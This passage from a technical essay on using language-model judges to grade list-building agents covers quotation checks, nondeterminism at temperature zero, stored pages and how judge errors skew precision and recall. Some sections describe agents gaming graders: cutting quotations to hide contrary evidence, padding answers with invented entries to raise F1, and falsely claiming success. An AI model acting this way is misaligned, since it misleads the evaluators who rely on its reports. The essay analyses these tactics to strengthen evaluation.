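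Deciding how much support a claim needs is partly a matter of judgement. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2025), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, had three judges compare 11,943 claims with transcripts and descriptions of the videos that Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited for them. The judges found between 3.7 and 18.7 percent of the claims unsupported, depending on the judge and the subject. In a sample of 102 claims, GPT-5.2, the strictest judge, rejected 12 that a human annotator accepted, which the researchers attribute to its stricter rule against overstatement. The judge's prompt therefore needs examples of borderline support, or the scores will depend heavily on which model does the judging.

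A quotation can be accurate and still come from a page that is wrong, out of date or unsuitable. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examined answers from ten search-equipped models to 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini classify 761,495 citations. In 30.6 percent of the citations, the answer distorted the page or stated something that wasn't on it. In 27.1 percent, the type of page was unsuitable for the subject, such as a personal blog for a medical question.

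These two failures were largely unrelated. GPT-5 misrepresented pages in 42.3 percent of citations but chose unsuitable pages in only 8.0 percent, while Claude Haiku misrepresented pages in 12.3 percent and chose unsuitable ones in 30.1 percent. A judge that checks only whether the passage supports the claim would miss most of Claude Haiku's faulty citations.

The exact rates are less certain than the contrast between them. The classifier agreed well with people on samples of 200, but Seo and colleagues could download pages from only 58 percent of the cited addresses, and an incomplete download could make a faithful citation look fabricated. They also didn't test whether the unsuitable pages were wrong, and a blog, for example, can give a trial's start date correctly.

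### Judges that issue receipts

A grading system can build these checks into the judge. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a judge for agents that handle personal tasks such as updating a budget report. SAURON can inspect the log of the agent's actions and the files and records as the agent left them.

In SAURON, a language model called the investigator looks for evidence and proposes short factual claims, each with the location of its source. A program compares exact values with the stored values, and a separate model checks claims that need interpretation. That model sees only the claim and the cited text, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. SAURON accepts a verdict only if the claims that pass these checks support it, and attaches those claims to the verdict as a receipt.

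The researchers compared SAURON with four other judges on 2,586 requirements from 100 tasks. People had labelled each requirement as met or unmet. Every judge ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The F1 here measures how well each judge found the unmet requirements, not how complete a list was.

| Judge | What it inspects besides the agent's reply | F1 | Cost of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAURON | Final state and log | 0.96 | $298 |
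| Gandalf | Final state | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Final state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | Nothing | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Final state and log | 0.52 | $235 |

This comparison doesn't isolate the value of receipts, because the judges also differ in what they can inspect and how they search. A further test used 637 task records with planted faults, including false claims of success, each paired with a clean record. SAURON caught 97 percent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 percent of the clean records. Gandalf caught 74 percent, with 7 percent false alarms. Autorubric caught 84 percent, with 13 percent false alarms, even when it also had the full log, so access to the evidence wasn't enough by itself to match SAURON.

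Removing SAURON's parts one at a time is more informative about quotation. On 860 requirements, removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15, far more than any other change. Removing all checks on the investigator's claims lowered F1 by 0.03 and cut the cost by 40 percent. Removing only the separate model that checks interpretation also lowered F1 by 0.03. Using that model instead of the program's exact comparisons made no measurable difference, but exact values were rare in this test.

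So most of the benefit came from looking in the right place, and some came from checking support. This test detected no benefit from having a program do the exact matching, but a program is still a better choice for that step because it gives the same result every time and anyone can rerun it.

The researchers come from the University of Arizona and Scale AI, which developed SAURON, and the tasks came from an internal collection, so an outside test would be useful. They reviewed all 65 of SAURON's disagreements with the human labels. All but three were about how to read the requirement, not what the evidence was, and in 48 SAURON had read it more strictly than people did. If a completeness task leaves open whether "began" means the first participant or the official opening, a receipt shows which reading the judge chose but not whether that reading is right.

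### Why quotations help precision more than recall

A single good passage can establish that an item belongs on the list, but there is usually no comparable passage showing that the list is complete. For example, a registry may have a page for each trial but no page identifying which trials the list's builders left out.

*Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) describes the underlying problem for databases of facts. If a physicist is missing from a database's list of Nobel Prize in Physics winners, the closed-world assumption is that anything missing is false, so the physicist didn't win, while under the open-world assumption the list may be incomplete, so the answer is unknown. The closed-world assumption makes sense for a company's list of employees or the teams in a major sports league, but for most collections of web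 pages only the open-world assumption is safe.

A judge can check completeness against two kinds of source. One is a closed list, such as an election authority's list of everyone who won a seat, which the judge can compare with the reference list name by name. The other is a stated total. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that 218 people have won the physics prize, a total that a program can compare with the number of winners in the database.

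A total is weaker evidence than a closed list. If a reliable source states that 50 trials qualify and the reference list has 48 correct ones, two are missing, but the total doesn't identify them. If the list has 50, it may still include one wrong trial and omit a correct one. The source must also count the same thing as the list. John Bardeen won the Nobel Prize in Physics twice, so the number of winners depends on whether the source counts him once or twice.

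The date matters too, since a judge can't use a total from June to confirm that a list of the whole year's events is complete. A judge that uses a total should therefore also quote its date and what it counts.

Even a passage that looks like a total can mislead. Jeffries's archive tool reported only how many documents it had fetched, but an agent could quote that line word for word as evidence that the archive held no more. When agents made false claims of this kind in their answers, judges from other companies accepted them in 136 of 148 verdicts.

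The judge can still prove that the list is incomplete by finding one trial that isn't on it and quoting a passage that proves the trial qualifies.

Rejections can also be hard to support with quotations. If a trial has the wrong start date, the judge can quote a page that gives the date as 2023. If the agent invented the trial, there is probably no page to quote. A system that requires a quotation for every rejection would leave invented entries as "not found", while one that requires quotations only for acceptances will reject correct entries whenever the search fails to find evidence for them. SAURON takes the second, stricter approach and marks a requirement as unmet if the investigation runs out of budget before settling it.

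### Evidence from the agent or from the judge

The agent under test can supply the evidence, as in PaperFindingBench, or the judge can search for it. Having the agent supply it is less work for the judge. If each of agent A's 40 entries involves three claims, the judge has at most 120 passages to check. If the judge had to find the evidence itself, with a limit of three searches per claim, it could run up to 360 searches and would also have to read the pages it opened.

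A score based on the agent's evidence also measures how well the agent quotes. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' test, Claude Opus 5 scored more than 38 percentage points below GPT-5.4 when only claims fully supported by their own quotations counted. After the judge searched the guideline sections for missing evidence, the gap was less than eight points. The first comparison may well suit someone who wants answers that are easy to check, but the second is better for finding out whether agent A's trials are correct, because an item can be true even if its quotation is poor.

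An agent can also quote selectively. If the registry gives the start date as "14 March 2024 (estimated)", the agent can end the quotation before "(estimated)", and the string search will still find it. It can also quote the one page that supports its entry and omit three that contradict it. AVeriTeC, one of the fact-checking datasets that Pavlíček and colleagues used, has a separate label for conflicting or cherry-picked evidence, but a judge that sees only the agent's passage can't apply it. If training rewards an agent for accepted items, quotations that hide problems will tend to score better, even if the agent doesn't intend to hide anything.

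Showing the judge the surrounding text removes the simplest version of this problem, and the judge probably doesn't need the whole page. Kumar and colleagues had a program select the three source sentences nearest to each claim, about 11 percent of the source. The judge still found 98 percent as many errors as with the full source, although false complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer. When the judge received the source without those sentences, false complaints nearly tripled. A judge that receives only part of a source may therefore reject correct items because the relevant sentence is in the other part.

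A judge that does its own search avoids the agent's selection, but it can retrieve the wrong page. Kumar and colleagues tested this by swapping in the source of a different answer:

| What the judge read besides the answer | Real errors found | False complaints per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source | 61% | 12.4 |
| The source of a different answer | 76% | 20.9 |
| The right source | 92% | 7.5 |

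The wrong source produced more complaints of every kind, and some happened to identify real errors. The counts are high partly because the researchers combined complaints from three runs. In a completeness task, a judge that retrieves the page of a similarly named trial might likewise reject a correct entry that it would have accepted without a page.

Adding a reference answer to the source improved the judge's accuracy by about five percentage points on questions with one correct answer. On news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct summary to the article lowered accuracy from 77 to 62 percent, averaged over correct and incorrect sentences. The judge began to reject true sentences that the added summary didn't include. An incomplete reference list could plausibly have the same effect, so it is safer to withhold the list until after the verdict.

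A sensible compromise is to start by showing the judge the agent's passage in context, then have the judge search for contradicting evidence where a mistake would matter most. Entries that would join a pooled reference list are good candidates for this search, because wrongly accepting one changes every agent's recall. The judge should see the claim but not the agent's argument for it.

Evidence that the judge finds isn't always independent of the agent's, because both may use the same search engine and many pages copy one another. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for detecting invented references in research papers, requires its judge to reject a reference if the only evidence for it is another paper's bibliography, which may have copied the same mistake. The judge needs an independent record, such as the publisher's page. Likewise, for agent A's trials, ten news sites that reprint one press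 release are only one source, even though all ten quotations are genuine.

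## What fixed seeds, low temperature and stored pages guarantee

A quotation on a saved page shows what the judge relied on, but it doesn't guarantee that the judge would reach the same verdict again. If the judge grades agent A's 40 entries on Monday and again on Tuesday, and the second time rejects two entries it had accepted, the measured precision falls from 0.75 to 0.70 although the answer hasn't changed. Run-to-run variation is this kind of difference between one judge's verdicts on the same input. Benchmark builders try to prevent it by fixing the model's random seed, lowering its temperature, and storing the pages it reads.

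### How a model picks its next word

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and the sum runs over all tokens. For example, a judge about to write its verdict might have a score of 2 for "correct", a score of 1 for "wrong", and no other plausible token.

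| Temperature | Probability of "correct" | Probability of "wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, but never changes which token that is. The sampling formula divides by the temperature, so at zero the software skips the formula and always picks the token with the highest score.

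When the temperature is above zero, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1. At a temperature of 1, it writes "correct" if the number is below 0.73 and "wrong" otherwise. A generator produces these numbers from a starting value, called the seed, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of draws.

A seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities. If the draw is 0.7310 and the probability of "correct" falls from 0.7311 to 0.7309, the verdict changes even with the same seed. A seed also doesn't make the judge more accurate, because it only repeats one of the verdicts the judge might have given. At temperature zero there are no draws, so the seed has no effect.

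### Why identical requests can differ at temperature zero

If the model always takes the token with the highest score, the same request should produce the same text. In practice it often doesn't, because the scores can change slightly.

Computers store these scores with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would add 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right as 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times. If it added the two fours first, it would get 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits but still round. In Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a short program adds the same eight numbers in many orders and gets 102 different totals. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two tokens have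 almost the same score.

Thinking Machines, an AI company, argues that the order of the additions changes mainly because the batch does. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide up the additions depends on how many requests there are. The rounding in one user's request therefore depends on how busy the server is, which that user can neither see nor control. A common explanation is that a graphics processor's many cores finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. The company argues that this isn't the main cause, because the processor gives exactly the same result when it repeats the same computation.

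One changed token can then alter the rest of the text, because each new token depends on the ones before it. Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

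The company then changed the code so that batch size no longer affected the order of the additions. With this batch-invariant code, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Batch-invariant software is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, the standard software produced 1,000 short texts in 26 seconds, while the first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds and an improved one took 42. The improved version therefore did about 38 percent less work per second. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss for such settings at roughly a third. Most grading can tolerate that slowdown, but only someone who runs the model on their own servers can make this change. *GYROval* notes that companies that offer models over the internet give no such guarantee.

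These forks matter more for judges that reason at length before their verdict than for judges that answer with a single word, because long reasoning may run to thousands of tokens, any of which could be the first to differ. If the judge also searches the web, one different word in a query can bring up different pages, and the judge then decides from different evidence.

### How temperature changes a judge's verdicts

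Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured how often two OpenAI models changed their verdicts as judges. The judges chose the better answer in each of 29 pairs, 50 times at a temperature of 1 and ten times at zero. The flip rate is the share of trials whose verdict differs from the most common one.

| Judge | Flip rate at temperature 1 | Flip rate at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.3% | 2.8% |
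| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.9% | 7.9% |

Setting the temperature to zero reduced flips, but GPT-4.1-mini still changed its verdict on seven of the 29 pairs, and on one of them it did so in half the trials. Yagubyan attributes these remaining flips to rounding and batching on OpenAI's servers. They could also have arisen because the experiment shuffled the order of the two answers between trials. A judge that always preferred the first answer would then flip about half the time, even if its output were perfectly repeatable.

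Running fewer trials may also account for part of the improvement at temperature zero, though probably only a small part. A judge that is evenly split on a pair will have an average flip rate of about 44 percent over 50 trials but only 38 percent over ten, because small samples are more often lopsided by chance.

Yagubyan chose pairs of similar quality to make the test hard. Flip rates were below 5 percent on knowledge questions and much higher on coding, writing and reasoning. Deciding whether a registry page gives a start date in 2024 is more like answering a knowledge question, so a judge grading completeness may flip less often than these averages suggest, at least if it reads the same page each time.

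A more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested GPT-5.4 at several temperatures from 0 to 1 on about 1,700 questions. The judge scored four answers to each question from 1 to 10, and it was right if it gave the best answer the highest score. With a single run, it was right 71 to 73 percent of the time at every temperature. Averaging the scores from eight runs raised this to 77.1 percent at temperature 0 and 81.5 percent at temperature 1.

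The gain at a temperature of zero is further evidence that the runs weren't identical, since averaging eight copies of one score would change nothing. The larger gain at 1 may not be a reason to grade lists at high temperatures. Lail and Markham counted ties as errors, and averaging eight runs at a temperature of 1 cut the share of ties from 20.4 to 4.5 percent, which could account for the entire improvement. A yes-or-no verdict on a single item has no ties of this kind. Both researchers work for Composo AI, which sells evaluation tools.

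*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) found almost no gain from combining repeated runs when models made yes-or-no decisions about whether conversations met certain criteria. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash each had a kappa between 0.70 and 0.72, regardless of the number of runs combined.

Other experiments also suggest that temperature affects the spread of a judge's scores more than their accuracy. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) ran a judge five times on each of 30 responses at three temperatures. The standard deviation of the scores for one response was typically 0.07 at temperature zero, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1, but the ranking by average score correlated with the true ranking at about 0.88 at all three temperatures. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) ran Llama and Gemini judges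 at four temperatures from 0.1 to 1 and found that their agreement with people hardly changed.

The information the judge receives can matter far more than temperature. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 answers to physics questions at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The table gives the average marking error. For comparison, human markers differed from each other by 0.051.

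| What the judge saw besides the answer | Marking error across the three temperatures |
|---|---|
| The right solution | 0.110 to 0.112 |
| No solution | 0.185 to 0.197 |
| A false solution | 0.358 to 0.369 |

Adjusting the temperature changed the error by at most about 0.01, while replacing the correct solution with an incorrect one more than tripled the error. For a completeness task, correcting the reference list would probably improve the verdicts more than tuning the temperature.

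### What providers promise

Most people who run judges rent them from a provider and depend on what it guarantees. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Advanced usage* describes outputs as "(mostly) deterministic" if the developer sends the same seed, prompt and settings each time. Each response includes a system fingerprint, a code that changes when OpenAI changes the configuration behind the model. According to OpenAI, this may happen a few times a year, and outputs can occasionally differ even when the seed, settings and fingerprint all match. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its cloud service, warns that such differences are "not uncommon".

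OpenAI may be phasing out the seed setting. A developer noted on its forum, in the post *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, that OpenAI has marked it as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Even at temperature zero, "results will not be fully deterministic", according to Anthropic documentation quoted by Didenko and colleagues.

Several recent reasoning models restrict the temperature setting or don't accept it. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency* reports the limits for the GPT and Gemini models it tested, and OpenRouter describes the change in Claude Opus 4.7.

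| Model | Can the user change the temperature? |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Only with reasoning switched off |
| Gemini 3 | Yes, but Google advises against it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No. OpenRouter ignores the setting |

A setting that the system ignores is worse than one it rejects, because there is no error message. A researcher can write "temperature = 0" in a script, and later in a paper, when the model never ran that way. A higher temperature can also fail to take full effect. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro took identical steps in more than 99 percent of runs at a temperature of 0.7, and that the service didn't fully apply the temperature until another sampling setting was also changed. Sending one request twenty times and counting the different outputs is a simple way to detect either problem.

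A newer reasoning model's scores may be less repeatable than those of the older judge it replaces. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026) graded the programming assignments of 23 students five times each. With GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, 65.2 percent of the students got the same total every time. With GPT-5, which required a temperature of at least 1, only 13.0 percent did, and one student's total varied by five points. The models differ in other ways, so temperature may not be the whole cause.

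### Miller's case against temperature zero

Even where the temperature setting works, Miller (2024) advises in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* against lowering it just to get steadier scores. Miller was writing about the model being tested, but the argument also applies to a judge.

A test score is uncertain for two reasons. The model may answer the same question differently each time, and a different set of questions would have given a different result. Running each question several times reduces the first kind of uncertainty, but only more questions can reduce the second. Setting the temperature to zero can convert the first kind into the second rather than remove it.

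Miller's example is a true-or-false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The average stays at one half, but the variance, a measure of spread, changes as follows:

| Temperature | Variance between questions | Variance from chance, one run | Total, one run | Total, average of four runs |
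|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

A single run is equally uncertain at either temperature. With four runs at a temperature of 1, the part of the uncertainty due to chance shrinks from 1/6 to 1/24, which halves the total. Four runs at a temperature of zero are identical, so they cost four times as much as one run and add no information, even though their consistency looks reassuring.

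In another of Miller's cases, temperature zero changes the score itself. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, its average score is 2/3. Three quarters of that range lies above one half, so at temperature zero the same model gets three quarters of the questions right, and its score rises from 0.67 to 0.75.

The same rounding affects a judge's errors. Suppose that at temperature 1 the judge accepts each of agent A's ten wrong entries with probability 0.3. It then makes three false acceptances per run on average, but none at temperature zero. If the probability is 0.6, it averages six at temperature 1 and makes ten at zero. Temperature zero can therefore remove errors or repeat them in every run, and the only way to tell which has happened is to check some of the verdicts by hand.

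Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, observed this all-or-nothing pattern. They had four models answer questions in coding, mathematics and social reasoning, with about 1,500 attempts per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. In the limit of temperature zero, a model either always solves a question or never does. Some questions it never solved at zero were easy for it at a slightly higher temperature. A judge could likewise be wrong about an item every time at zero and right most of the time at 0.2.

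Miller's advice is less compelling for a judge than for a model being tested. Miller makes an exception for anyone who wants to study the model at the new temperature, and a benchmark can define its judge as the model at temperature zero and measure that judge's errors. The better reason to grade several times at a higher temperature is that disagreements among the grades show which items are borderline, so a person can check those first.

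### Ten identical wrong verdicts

Comparing runs does not reveal errors that the judge makes every time. One of agent A's wrong entries is the trial that began in November 2023, whose registry record first appeared in January 2024. A judge that confuses the two dates will probably do so in every run. The table shows what could happen if such a judge graded that trial and two others ten times.

| What the sources show | Right verdict | Times accepted in ten runs | Majority verdict |
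|---|---|---|---|
| Start date of 14 March 2024 | Accept | 10 | Accept |
| Start date of 14 November 2023, record posted on 9 January 2024 | Reject | 10 | Accept |
| Start date of 28 December 2024, but a press release mentions January 2025 | Accept | 6 | Accept |

The judge gives the same verdicts on the first two trials in all ten runs, but it is wrong about one of them. Its verdict varies only for the trial with the press release, where the majority verdict is right, so repeating the runs doesn't reveal the error. If the judge grades everything else correctly, it accepts 31 of the 40 entries in six of the runs, for a measured precision of 0.775. In the other four, it also wrongly rejects the trial with the press release, so the two errors cancel and the measured precision equals the true value of 0.75.

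A majority vote makes the judge's more frequent verdict even more frequent. If the judge accepts a correct item 80 percent of the time, a vote over three independent runs accepts it 90 percent of the time. If the judge accepts it 40 percent of the time, the vote lowers this to 35 percent. In Yagubyan's data, a single verdict matched the majority of all 50 trials 86.6 percent of the time, and it took a vote over eleven trials to reach 95 percent. These figures measure how quickly a vote settles on the judge's usual verdict. They don't measure whether that verdict was right, because Yagubyan didn't compare the judge's verdicts with people's.

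In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026), two small judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored 300 responses from 0 to 100 three times each, and nine people scored the same responses.

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average excess over people's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 23.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 9.5 points |

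The people agreed closely with each other, with an average correlation of 0.967, so unreliable human scores can't explain the gap. The more consistent judge was less accurate. Both judges are weak by current standards, and a strong judge would surely agree with people more often. But only the human scores exposed the problem with these two, and repeating the runs would not have done so. Finding such systematic errors is the purpose of a calibration set, a sample of items labelled by people and graded by the judge.

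### What sampling settings never touch

Temperature and seeds affect only how the model turns its input into text. If the judge searches the web, its input can still change between runs, because search results and page contents can change.

Search rankings change constantly. If the registry page for one of agent A's trials was eighth in the results on Monday and twelfth on Friday, a judge that reads the top ten will find it only on Monday. Even repeatable code would then give "supported" on Monday and "not found" on Friday. Pages change too, so verdicts from different days may differ and both be right.

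The judge can change without notice too. Using a dated model name, where the provider offers one, prevents a switch to a newer model but not changes to the servers that run the dated one. Lail and Markham note that Microsoft's cloud service can replace a deployment silently, and that their error margins don't cover this because they collected all their data once. Regrading a small fixed set of old answers every month, using stored pages, would reveal most such changes. Without the stored pages, a change in the web could look like a change in the judge.

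The agent being graded can also act differently from run to run. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* ran several agents five times on each of 20 questions and counted the different sequences of actions. An agent based on Llama 3.1 70B averaged 2.3 sequences per question at temperature zero and 3.3 at 0.7. One based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 1.0 at temperature zero and 1.7 at 0.7. Each agent was equally accurate at both temperatures. A completeness task usually takes many more searches than answering a single question, so two runs of the same agent may well return noticeably different lists.

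A change in the score can thus come from the agent, the judge or both. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, found both sources of change when testing how models respond to harmful requests. Four small models responded to 876 such requests with five seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full help. Even at temperature zero, between 5 and 12 percent of the requests got different labels with different seeds. One model had 81 requests with differing labels, and the judge alone caused the difference in at least nine of them.

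Separating the agent's variation from the judge's takes repeated runs of both. One could run agent A five times on the same task and have the judge grade each answer three times. Differences among the three gradings of one answer come from the judge, or from the web if the pages aren't stored. Differences among the five answers' average scores come mostly from the agent. The fifteen scores aren't independent, and Miller warns that pooling repeated answers to the same question as if they were independent gives the wrong error margin. The margin should be calculated from the average for each task, and rerunning the agent on the same few tasks can't replace testing it on more tasks.

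### Page snapshots and fixed collections

A grading system can store web content, most simply as page snapshots, so that later changes to the web don't affect a repeated grading. To repeat a grading, the system needs the pages that the judge quoted, each query, the ranked list of results, and the exact text that the software extracted from each page. The best time to save a page is when the agent opens it, before a price or date on it can change.

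Snapshots work well for checking an old verdict but less well for running a new judge, which may write a query with no stored results or follow a link to an unsaved page. The system must then either use the live web, where results can change, or return nothing, which leads to false rejections. A new agent causes the same difficulty on a larger scale.

A fixed corpus gives every system the same closed collection of documents and a search engine that covers only that collection, so anyone who repeats a query gets the same results at any time. BrowseComp-Plus, which Zhao and colleagues used to test their verification method, has 830 questions and about 100,000 documents. Some are documents that people confirmed as evidence for the answers, and others look relevant but don't contain the answer.

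Scores on a fixed corpus are comparable only if they were obtained with the same search engine. BrowseComp-Plus reported that, on the same documents, GPT-5 answered 55.9 percent of the questions with a simple keyword search and 70.1 percent with a better search model.

RetroSearch, which the company FutureSearch built for its benchmark Deep Research Bench, is closer to ordinary web research. It gives agents a large set of stored web pages instead of the live web. FutureSearch found that agents did about as well with the stored pages as on the live web, which suggests that using them doesn't change average results much. Individual tasks could still be easier or harder than they are online.

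Both approaches reduce coverage. If an agent's answer includes a correct item whose only evidence lies outside the collection, a judge confined to the collection can't confirm it. This is a real risk, since AVeriTeC's archived pages lacked some of the annotators' sources for most claims. A collection built around a reference list may also contain good evidence for the listed items and little for the ones the list's builders missed, so a judge using it would tend to leave those missed items unconfirmed.

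A small collection can also make the judge look better than it is, as Pavlíček and colleagues found when they moved their judge from small stores of passages to all of Wikipedia. A judge's results on a fixed corpus therefore may not predict how well it would do on the open web.

Stored pages also go out of date. A list of trials that was complete in March stays complete for the pages stored in March, so the same test can be used to compare old and new agents. But the test gradually stops measuring whether an agent can find what is on the web today. The longer a public collection stays in use, the more likely its documents and answers are to end up in training data.

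With a fixed corpus, unlike a live search, the number of items that qualify according to the documents doesn't change. A model could check all 100,000 documents against a completeness task's condition to find the total. Graders could then calculate recall against that total, though only for what the collection contains. BrowseComp-Plus wasn't built for this, since its questions ask for a single answer instead of a full set.

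### What each measure fixes

| Measure | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed seed | The random draws | Rounding, server changes and the accuracy of the verdict |
| Temperature zero | The random choice between tokens | Rounding, and errors that the judge repeats every time |
| Batch-invariant code | The order of additions, so that the same input gives the same text on the same hardware and software | Any change in the input. Users of a rented model can't switch it on |
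| Dated model name | Which model does the judging | Changes to the provider's servers, which a system fingerprint may reveal |
| Repeated grading with a majority vote | Most chance flips, and it identifies borderline items | Errors that the judge makes in most runs |
| Repeated runs of the agent | Lucky or unlucky single runs | The judge's errors and the choice of tasks |
| Page snapshots | The text that the judge read | New queries and pages that nobody saved |
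| Fixed corpus with a fixed search engine | The results of any query | Items outside the collection, later changes, and performance on the live web |

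## How the judge's errors change the reported scores

Mistakes that a judge makes in every run carry over fully into the published precision and recall, whereas random flips in its verdicts partly average out. The effect of these repeated mistakes on a score depends on how often the judge makes each kind of error and how many of the agent's items are wrong.

### From true precision to reported precision

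Suppose a share P of an agent's items is correct. The judge accepts a share of these equal to its sensitivity. It also accepts a share of the wrong items equal to 1 minus its specificity. Adding the two groups gives

reported precision = sensitivity × P + (1 − specificity) × (1 − P)

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) uses the same formula for the share of any model's answers that a judge marks as correct. For a judge with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.80, the formula simplifies to 0.20 + 0.70 × P.

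| True precision | Reported precision | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.90 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 (agent A) | 0.725 | −0.025 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.41 | +0.11 |
| 0 | 0.20 | +0.20 |

This judge marks good agents down and poor agents up. A flawless list reads 0.90, and a list of pure inventions reads 0.20.

When an agent is nearly perfect, most of the judge's rejections are mistakes. If 98 of 100 items are correct, this judge rejects about ten correct items and one or two wrong ones. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) gives a similar calculation for judges that look for errors in medical agents' work. If 1 percent of cases contained an error, 25 percent of the best judge's warnings would be right, and if 5 percent of cases did, 63 percent of its warnings would be right.

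Subtracting the formula for one agent from the formula for another shows what happens to the gap between them, if the judge has the same error rates for both:

reported gap = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true gap

The multiplier, called Youden's index or J, is 0.70 here, so two agents with true precisions of 0.75 and 0.65 appear seven points apart instead of ten. Distinguishing a seven-point gap from chance takes roughly twice as many items as distinguishing a ten-point gap.

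J can be much lower than 0.70. Fiedler measured it for two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, on exam questions in four subjects. The judges read a model's reasoning with its final answer removed and decided whether the reasoning led to the right choice. J ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the subject, the judge and the model under test. At 0.09, a true gap of ten points would appear as a gap of about one point.

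### How padding raises recall

If the judge's error rates are the same for every agent and J is above zero, its errors don't change the order of agents on precision. They can still change the order on recall or F1. Suppose agent B (not the cautious agent in the pooling example) returns 100 items, of which 30 are correct. Agent A also returned 30 correct items, but only ten wrong ones, compared with agent B's 70.

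Suppose the grading system checks each item on the web and divides the number of accepted items by 50, the known total. The judge accepts 27 correct items from each agent, plus two wrong items from agent A and 14 from agent B.

| | A, true | A, reported | B, true | B, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Recall | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

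Padding raises agent B's apparent recall from 0.60 to 0.82, because each wrongly accepted item takes the place of one that agent B never found. The gap in F1 shrinks from 0.27 to 0.10.

The judge can also reverse the agents' order, even with the same error rates for both. A cautious agent that returns 20 items, all correct, has a true F1 of 0.57, above agent B's 0.40. The judge accepts 18 of the 20, so the cautious agent's reported F1 is 0.51, below agent B's 0.55.

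An agent can sometimes raise its reported F1 by padding its answer with made-up entries. If the total used to compute recall is fixed, an extra entry raises F1 on average when its chance of acceptance is more than half the current F1. So if a judge accepts 20 percent of wrong items, made-up entries tend to raise the score of any agent whose reported F1 is below 0.40. Scores that low are common on hard benchmarks.

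One-to-one matching to a reference list limits false acceptances. A wrong entry can only gain credit if the judge mistakes it for a particular reference item that no other entry has claimed. Agent B's 30 correct entries claim 30 of the 50 reference items, so at most 20 of its 70 wrong entries can reach the judge. If the judge accepts a fifth of those, agent B gets four false acceptances instead of 14. Its measured recall is then 0.62 and its F1 0.41, both close to the true values. The judge would probably accept fewer than a fifth, since it would have to confuse two specific names rather than misread a web page.

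A pooled list offers much less protection, because a false acceptance can add a wrong item to the list. Suppose agents A and B supply the whole pool, and both found the same 30 correct items, of which the judge accepted 27. The judge also accepted 2 wrong items from agent A and 14 different wrong items from agent B, so the pool holds 43 items. Agent A's recall is then 29/43, or 0.67, and agent B's is 41/43, or 0.95, although both truly found 0.60 of the items. Agent B scores higher because its accepted errors count as items that it found and agent A missed.

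Suppose a third agent returns all 50 correct items and nothing else. The judge accepts 45 of them, which brings the pool to 61 items.

| Agent | True recall | Recall against the pool of 61 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.48 |
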